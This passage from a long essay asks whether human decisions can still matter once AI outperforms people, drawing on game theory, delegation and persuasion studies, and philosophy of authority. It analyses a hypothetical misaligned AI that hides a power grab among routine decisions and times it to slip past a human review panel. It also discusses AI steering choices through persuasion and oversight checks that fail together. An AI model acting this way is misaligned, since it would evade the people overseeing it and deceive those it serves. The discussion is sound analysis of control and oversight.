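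Rivalry may also leave less time to adjust. *Technological change and the international system* finds, from two hundred years of evidence, that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among them, because they fear attack or coercion. *Globalisation and the Future of the Welfare State* finds that economic competition, by contrast, doesn't necessarily cause a "race to the bottom" in welfare spending. It argues that such spending can even make a country more competitive if its industries supply one another and benefit from scale. But the welfare states that have survived globalisation all relied on human workers.

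Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, answered MacInnes in the next talk. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, he used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread, to argue that competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

A simple game shows how this could work, using invented numbers that are not Patell's. Two states each get 3 points a year if both maintain their citizens' welfare, and 2 if neither does. If only one cuts welfare to pay for weapons, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose each state maintains welfare until the other cuts it, and then cuts its own for good. Compared with never cutting, a state that cuts first gains one point that year and loses one in every later year. A state that values each year more than half as much as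 the year before does better by not cutting.

This game assumes that each state can see what the other is doing, respond in time, and survive one bad year. AI threatens the last assumption most, because even a short lead might be decisive. The number of states also matters, because if one of twenty cheats, a state that punishes it by cutting welfare and arming also frightens the eighteen that kept their word. Still, America and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, so a two-player game is not absurd.

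### Rivals with an advantage in what they want

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates human labour from human values. He thinks people will certainly lose as workers. But parents can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at fighting themselves, and AI could likewise earn money and fight wars for people, who would supply the aims. Carlsmith finds this strange, but uses it to ask whether good values would be at a disadvantage even if alignment worked perfectly.

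Some races leave every competitor worse off. Two countries may both buy weapons they would rather do without, or two civilisations may waste galaxies' worth of fuel trying to settle space first. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, because everyone involved would prefer to slow down and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

Carlsmith worries more about rivals whose values give them an advantage. His example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They are a counterexample to the assumption, which optimists often make, that good agents can copy any strategy that works. That assumption holds when someone who wants happy people competes with an AI that wants paperclips, because both can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. But suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get you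 to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would refuse, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and would happily sign a treaty against burning galaxies. Locusts would burn the galaxy and would gain nothing from a treaty.

A government also faces more ordinary disadvantages against a ruthless rival if it won't lie, has to protect fragile human bodies, or stops to check whether its plans cause suffering. Carlsmith's answer is to prevent the worst competitors from arising or growing too strong, which could mean limits on reproduction, weapons and space settlement. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of such control.

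One reader of the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, because whoever reaches a distant place first can fortify it with few resources. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. But the reader admitted that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack.

Competition might also favour some things that people love, such as friendship, play and democracy. Beren Millidge suggests this in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of his December workshop talk on how human values could survive among many competing AIs. A reader of the LessWrong version doubted this suggestion, because AIs could merge or copy themselves. Humans make friends partly because they need help from people with different interests. An AI surrounded by its own copies might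 get that help without friendship.

### Two blocs and a small difference in growth

Suppose two blocs start with equal economies. One leaves every decision to AI and grows by 100% a year. The other keeps humans in charge, which slows its growth to 90% a year. The ratio of the second economy to the first then falls by 5% each year (1.9 ÷ 2 = 0.95). After 40 years the second economy is about 13% as large as the first (0.95⁴⁰), or about 11% of the combined total.

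By then the second bloc's economy would also be about 140 billion times its original size, which no planet could support. Growth would have to stop much earlier, and the result depends on what stops it. Suppose each bloc has its own land and energy, enough for an economy 1,000 times the original size. The first bloc reaches that limit in ten years, the second gets there less than ten months later, and they are equal again. But if both draw on a common pool of resources, and the pool runs out when their combined economy has grown 1,000-fold, the second bloc gets about 37% of it.

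A treaty that divided the resources equally at the start would therefore protect the second bloc without slowing anyone's growth. The first bloc would still reach its limit sooner, so the treaty would have to hold during the months when that bloc was ahead.

If it were easier to defend than to attack, the second bloc would be protected for a while. It is safe for about 21 years if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and for about 45 years if the attacker needs ten times. After that, it is safe only if growth has slowed or defence has become easier still.

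The result depends just as much on how far human control is assumed to slow growth. If human control lowered growth only from 100% to 99%, the second bloc would still hold 45% after 40 years. But the slowdown could get worse as AI gets faster, because humans would still take just as long to read a report.

A bloc with a small share of the world economy can also still govern itself. Switzerland produces less than 1% of the world's output, and its citizens vote on national questions several times a year. The people of the second bloc would lose self-government only if the first bloc could conquer them, bully them or buy up what they need, or if they gave up human control to avoid falling behind.

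### Advice, property and cheap support

If everyone had an aligned AI adviser, people would be unlikely to lose power without noticing. The adviser could warn a factory owner that automating the board would eventually leave the owner with nothing to decide. But the owner might automate it anyway because a rival had just done so. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, which could negotiate for people much as Krier's agents would. Delegates for ten thousand owners might agree overnight on a rule that humans would take years to negotiate. This could prevent many races that everyone regrets, though it would do less to stop someone who expects to win.

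Property and law have outlasted many changes of power, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that property won't protect people's influence, because England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats' later history supports both points. The Grosvenor family still owns large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia, but the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. If humans did as well as the Grosvenors, they would pass the *livelihood* test and mostly fail the *role* test.

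Keeping people alive and comfortable might cost a rich AI economy very little. People today use energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Land is a bigger expense, since farming takes up nearly half of the habitable surface, though better technology could reduce that. Abundance makes generosity easier, but someone with power still has to want to be generous. By most estimates, lifting everyone out of extreme poverty would cost well under 1% of the world's income each year, yet hundreds of millions of people are still extremely poor.

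A single authority could end the race, because it would have no rival to fall behind. It could let humans take a month over a decision. This is a good answer to MacInnes and to the example of the two blocs, but it doesn't address the intelligence curse. A ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers has little reason to care what people want, and with no rivals, the people have nobody else to turn to. So ending competition would remove only one of the threats to human influence. People would also need to be able to remove or restrain the authority even if it had no use for them.

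### People who hand over judgement anyway

Some people already let AI decide personal matters for them without any competitive pressure to do so. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), by Douglas, Duvenaud and others, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, came up in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships. Some users had Claude write messages to people in their lives and apparently sent them word for word.

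Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 severe cases among them. The researchers also found that such conversations had become more common over time and that users rated them more highly than others. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to offer more of them, even if nobody intends to weaken anyone's judgement.

The study measured the potential for harm, and usually could not show what people did after they closed the chat. It also doesn't show whether they would have judged better on their own, or after asking a domineering friend. It covers private life, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with institutions.

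A 2025 Polish study looked at four centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Relying on AI may have made the doctors less attentive, but the study was not an experiment, and changes in the patients or workload could also explain the drop. If the effect is real, hospitals may find it harder to go back to working without AI when they need to.

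Such studies are evidence that people hand over judgement, but not that they can never take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by making them do every tenth colonoscopy without AI. But a country that had used only AI judges for forty years would have to find people who still knew how to try a case, and persuade everyone else to accept their verdicts.

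## Can human decisions matter when AI decides better?

Suppose that country keeps its human judges, and no rival pressures it to replace them. It still has to choose whose verdicts to follow. If AI judges would convict far fewer innocent people, using human judges puts innocent defendants at greater risk of prison. So the visions' promises may conflict, and neither better writing nor an end to competition would fix that.

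### The argument from better decisions

Most hopeful visions include some version of these three claims:

1. AI makes better decisions than people do, judged by people's own standards.
2. Society does not knowingly accept much worse outcomes than it could have.
3. Human choices determine important outcomes.

The first claim combines cognitive dominance with successful alignment, the second is part of what makes the future good, and the third is meaningful agency. If a human council has the final say over an AI but always decides as the AI would have, abolishing the council would change nothing. If it decides differently, the results will usually be worse, and by the second claim society will not tolerate that for long.

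The claims do not strictly contradict each other. A driver who follows her satnav every day could still turn left when it tells her to turn right, and she would end up somewhere else. She has meaningful agency under the definition even if she never disobeys. But a society in that position would have to preserve a power it expects to do harm whenever anyone uses it. The British monarch's right to refuse a bill has lasted partly because everybody knows the monarch won't use it.

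### A thousand decisions

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an AI answers 99% correctly, a panel of humans answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. The AI makes 10 mistakes and the panel makes 100. They disagree on 108 questions, and the panel is right on only 9 of those. If the panel wins every disagreement, society ends up with 100 mistakes, as many as it would have without the AI.

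The panel would do better to intervene less often. If it recognised 6 of the 9 cases where it was right, and wrongly overruled the AI in only 3 of the other 99, the total would fall from 10 mistakes to 7. Some people can do this with today's simpler algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice about bail. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. This advantage may not last, because a judge who knows something useful could tell the AI and let it reconsider.

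Assuming independent errors favors the panel, because hard questions tend to mislead both people and AI. If the panel answered only half of the AI's 10 missed questions correctly, the two would disagree 100 times and the panel would be right in 5. Even if the panel answered all 10 correctly, it would be right in only 10 of 110 disagreements. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction on real forecasting questions. Telling the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

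Current AI is far below 99% accuracy on many of the tasks that matter for supervising it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They deliberately chose tasks that were hard for models. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

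But nobody knew which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of combining the answers, and on average these methods did slightly worse than using whichever source was better overall. Showing people the model's suggestions did not solve the problem either. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without its suggestions and 20.6% with them. The comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but it fits earlier research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed over a hundred experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came on tasks where the AI was already better than the people, which under cognitive dominance would be every cognitive task.

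The calculation changes if the AI may be misaligned, because its worst decisions would then be deliberate. Suppose a misaligned AI would hide one power grab among the 1,000 decisions, and that the grab would do as much harm as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. Letting the panel overrule the AI whenever they disagree causes 90 extra ordinary mistakes. If the panel would stop the grab 90% of the time, it is worth having if the chance of misalignment exceeds 1%. But a clever AI would choose a moment when the panel was likely to agree. If the panel would stop the grab only 10% of the time, the chance of misalignment has to exceed 9% for the panel to be worth having.

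### Decisions without a better answer

The first claim assumes there is a better answer to find, but sometimes people make an answer right by choosing it. Suppose a fishing village has run out of fish and has to decide whether to build a concert hall or a rowing lake. If it picks the concert hall, in twenty years it will have choirs, music teachers and children who can't imagine living without music. If it picks the lake, those children will feel the same about rowing. An AI could predict both futures perfectly and still be unable to determine which one the village should prefer, because what the villagers will care about depends on what they choose.

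Other options are hard to rank. A student may be unable to say whether she would be better off as a lawyer or a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. Some philosophers conclude that neither career is better, but that they aren't equal either. If so, she gives up nothing by deciding for herself. Many public decisions are similar, such as choosing in 2040 between a budget that favours pensioners in Ohio and one that favours children in Texas.

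This defence of human choice doesn't require people to know best. The more familiar argument is that people should decide how AI behaves because they know what is good for them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that supporters of that argument have to show that people would be better off as a result. They could hardly show this under cognitive dominance. Human choice is easier to defend where the AI has no better answer.

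Some AI safety researchers want to divide decisions roughly this way. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a plan in which AI deals with urgent risks while people keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, would hand over those decisions too, provided the AIs were wise and virtuous. Adelstein argues in an essay for Forethought that if some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, then on standard views we should pursue them even when we want something else. That would leave fewer choices without a better answer, but it would not eliminate them, since two futures could both be excellent yet impossible to rank.

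An AI can predict the village's choice without taking anything away from it, but an AI that shapes the choice is a much bigger problem, and persuasive AI already exists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after chatting with an AI, compared with 24–34% after chatting with the different groups of human persuaders.

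Choices in which no option is better are probably the easiest for an AI to steer unnoticed. If an AI talks a doctor into the wrong diagnosis, the patient gets worse and somebody may investigate. If it talks the village into choosing the concert hall over the lake, the villagers will be as glad of the hall in twenty years as they would have been of the lake, so no bad outcome would prompt an investigation. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) lists six ways to reduce someone's agency, and only one is to stop their actions from succeeding. Influencing what they want or believe can work just as well while leaving them free to act.

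### Raz and the price of deciding for oneself

The second claim is also open to doubt, because societies put up with bad outcomes for the sake of freedom. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and a much lower speed limit would save many of them, but drivers would hate it. If people value making their own decisions, they may accept that some will be worse than an AI's.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to think about when that sacrifice is worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his "normal justification thesis", under which you should normally accept someone's authority if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. For example, if you want to recover from an infection and a pharmacist knows the right dose better than you do, you follow the label.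 Raz also thought that an authority's directive replaces your own judgement of the reasons behind it, so you use the pharmacist's dose rather than averaging it with your guess.

This seems to give AI authority over almost everything, but *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) resists that conclusion by treating AI's advice as one reason to weigh against others, partly so that people keep their skills. However, an AI with better judgement than ours will usually have weighed our reasons already. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that good advice can't hurt a perfectly rational person but can hurt someone who misjudges how much the adviser's information overlaps with their own. A patient who lowers the recommended dose because she is small may not realise that the AI has already allowed for her weight.

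Raz made an exception that is more useful here, for cases where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well. Government psychologists might find you better friends than you would, but you should still choose your own. The same is true of a present for your mother, even if a friend has better taste. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's main thesis with the example of a financial adviser. You might well get richer by doing everything she tells you, but she has no right to demand it.

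These examples are convincing because the loss is small and falls on the person who decides. Elections are different because voters' choices can do great harm to other people. If voters insisted on running the hospitals themselves and 5,000 more patients died each year than under AI management, those patients would have died for the sake of everyone else's sense of control. Even so, *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) argues that one important objection to rule by those who know best still applies to AI, though most do not. The objection is that a people governed by AI would have too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together.

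Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807, after twenty years of petitions and boycotts, was an achievement of that kind. But British ships carried off hundreds of thousands of Africans in those twenty years. If an AI could have ended the trade in 1787, it would have been wrong to let it continue so that the British could grow morally by ending it themselves. Donahue's objection is a good reason to leave people some moral work, as long as victims don't suffer as a result.

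So Raz's exception protects private life fairly well and politics only in part. Some people would accept that. One commenter on Adelstein's essay at Forethought suggested that people might live freer lives than we do even under a benevolent emperor. But in both private life and politics, the exception applies only if the choice is really yours. If an AI has spent years adjusting your taste in friends, you still end up with worse friends than it could have found, but without the benefit of having really chosen them yourself.

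### A veto as insurance

People could accept AI's decisions almost all the time but keep a veto in case something goes wrong. The calculation about misalignment supports this, since even a small chance of a terrible decision can justify a burdensome check. A veto also helps with a difficulty in Raz's theory. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz required people to be able to judge an authority's record for themselves. We can count the patients an AI saves, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI prevented a war or only claimed to.

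That difficulty also weakens the veto, because a council that can't judge the AI's record will struggle to know when to object. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. A council could keep every decision but rely on the AI for all its information about them, which would leave it no good way of choosing when to use its veto.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some idea of how this happens. The 46 physicians in the study answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with AI help. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer 92% of the time if the AI gave no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it gave one. The citations mostly made the doctors more willing to accept the advice, when they should have made it easier to check.

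A council could partly protect itself against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to keep its messages to about 50 words and spend about a minute and a half on each. Without those limits, its replies averaged nearly 300 words and appeared almost at once. So council members could write down their own view first, then read a short case from the AI and another from a rival system. These precautions seem well worth taking now, but they would help less under cognitive dominance. A large enough gap in ability can outweigh such limits, just as a chess grandmaster with one minute on the clock can still beat most people who have an hour.

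Rost also warns that several checks may fail at once. A central bank answers to parliament, the courts and the press, and if one of them misses a mistake, another may catch it. But each can do so only if it understands roughly what the bank is doing. If nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, adding a second committee to oversee it doesn't help much.

A veto must also be enforceable. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea of the kind slave-owner to superintelligence and concludes that even an AI that asked what we wanted would dominate us unless we could stop it. That is a very high standard, but a council with a working off switch would come closer to meeting it than one with only a written right to object. The switch is most useful early on, while people still doubt the AI's motives and can still understand some of what it does. If they ever became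 certain that the AI was aligned, they would no longer need the switch as a safeguard.

### Being right and being in charge

Suppose your neighbour correctly works out who burgled your house and locks the thief in his cellar for exactly as long as a court would have. He has reached the right verdict and the right sentence, but he had no authority to impose either. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) similarly argues that you can justify a decision without showing that the right people made it in the right way.

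Estlund argues that expertise can justify authority, but only if every reasonable person can accept the claim to expertise. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" sounds like a better justification for authority than "because there are more of us". He thought Estlund's condition came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Mulligan adds that reasonable people object to democracy too, so the condition would rule out every form of government.

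AI might pass Estlund's test on some subjects. After thirty years of falling death rates, no reasonable person would deny that it understood medicine. On abortion, though, reasonable people would still dispute whether it had any moral expertise. Estlund's argument therefore counts against an AI that takes charge of such questions because it knows best. It is less clear that the argument counts against an AI that voters have put in charge, since he says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be legitimate bosses.

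Legitimacy also depends partly on results. In a later paper, Estlund concedes that many defences of democracy still need to show that it makes reasonably good decisions, at least compared with experts who would rule people for their own good. If democratic government caused thousands of deaths a year that AI would have prevented, its decisions would be hard to defend as reasonably good.

Democracy may have an advantage that comparing decisions alone would miss. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that the available options can depend on who is choosing. During a drought, a town might obey a hosepipe ban it had voted for but ignore a slightly better one that an AI had imposed, so the vote would lead to a better result even though the plan was worse. But a wise AI would know this and recommend a vote, so the argument supports voting only where people would resist being told what to do.

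Of the five ways out, legitimacy is least weakened by accurate prediction, since a country with perfect exit polls would still have to count the votes. It also gives people a strong reason to forbid manipulation, because a vote means little if an AI has engineered it. But it does not help them detect manipulation, which was UniGov's difficulty with the Host.

So human decisions can still matter when AI decides better, but in fewer cases than the third claim suggests. They matter most where no option is better than the others or where people willingly accept the consequences of their own mistakes, and least where the stakes are high and there is a right answer, as in war, disease and the control of AI itself.

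### The seven cases compared

The table sets the seven cases against the six tests.

| Case | Role | Livelihood | Stability | Purpose | Disagreement | Transition | What it gives up | Keeps cognitive dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company essays | Unclear: AI may run economic policy | Partly: taxes and dividends, if governments keep paying | Partly: democracies lead and agree limits | Partly: people enjoy what AI does better | Mostly left to existing politics | Partly: the 2026 plan to slow down | A clear account of the long run | Eventually |
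| The Culture and handover | Local votes; AI has the final say on the largest matters | Yes, while the AI stays kind | Yes, if no rival AI is stronger | Partly: hobbies and adventures | The Culture lets people leave; under full handover, AI decides | Weak: nobody knows how to ensure kind AI | Final authority | Yes |
| *Deep Utopia* | Private life only | Assumed | Assumed | The fullest answer | Barely discussed | Skipped | The usefulness of human effort | Yes, and goes further |
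| Tools and merging | Yes, while the limits hold or for those who merge | Partly: some jobs and public funds | Weak: agents outcompete tools | Yes with tools: work still matters | Partly: decentralised power | Partly: chip controls and liability | Faster progress, or human nature as it is | No with tools; merging tries to catch up |
| Many communities | People choose how and where to live | Only with guaranteed land or income | Only with a strong enforcer | Each community finds its own | The best answer, except over children and shared places | Mostly skipped | Any exit from the enforcer | Yes |
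| Viatopia | People reflect, unless AI does it for them | Abundance, but no agreed shares | Only if everyone waits | Left open | Postponed | Weak: some big choices come first | Early permanent gains | Allows it |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Everyday policy; AI controls the weapons | Yes, while Congress pays | Treaty, inspections and a growth limit | Little detail | Votes, AI bargaining and auctions | The most detailed, but needs a wise president | Final control after about 2040 | Delayed, then yes |

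Comparing the *role* column with the last one shows that none of the cases clearly lets unenhanced humans keep the final say over the largest decisions while AI does everything better. Tool AI and Plan A keep people in charge only until someone builds such an AI.

The seven rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The company essays, *Deep Utopia* and viatopia mostly leave open who decides, which doesn't show that people can't. The cases also overlap, since Scott Alexander wrote the Archipelago essay, defends handover and contributed passages to Plan A. The other columns don't follow the pattern. For example, whether people get paid seems to depend much more on politics than on how good AI's decisions are.

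The proposal for many communities fits the pattern worst. AI remains better than humans at every cognitive task, yet people still make a decision that changes almost everything about their lives, because an AI smarter than both the climber and the woman who wants to upload her mind has no better answer than they do to which of them is living well. Millions of such choices would also shape what kinds of society exist. The proposal fails for the enforcer's decisions, which do have better and worse answers, and on the island where the Host has taught people what to want.
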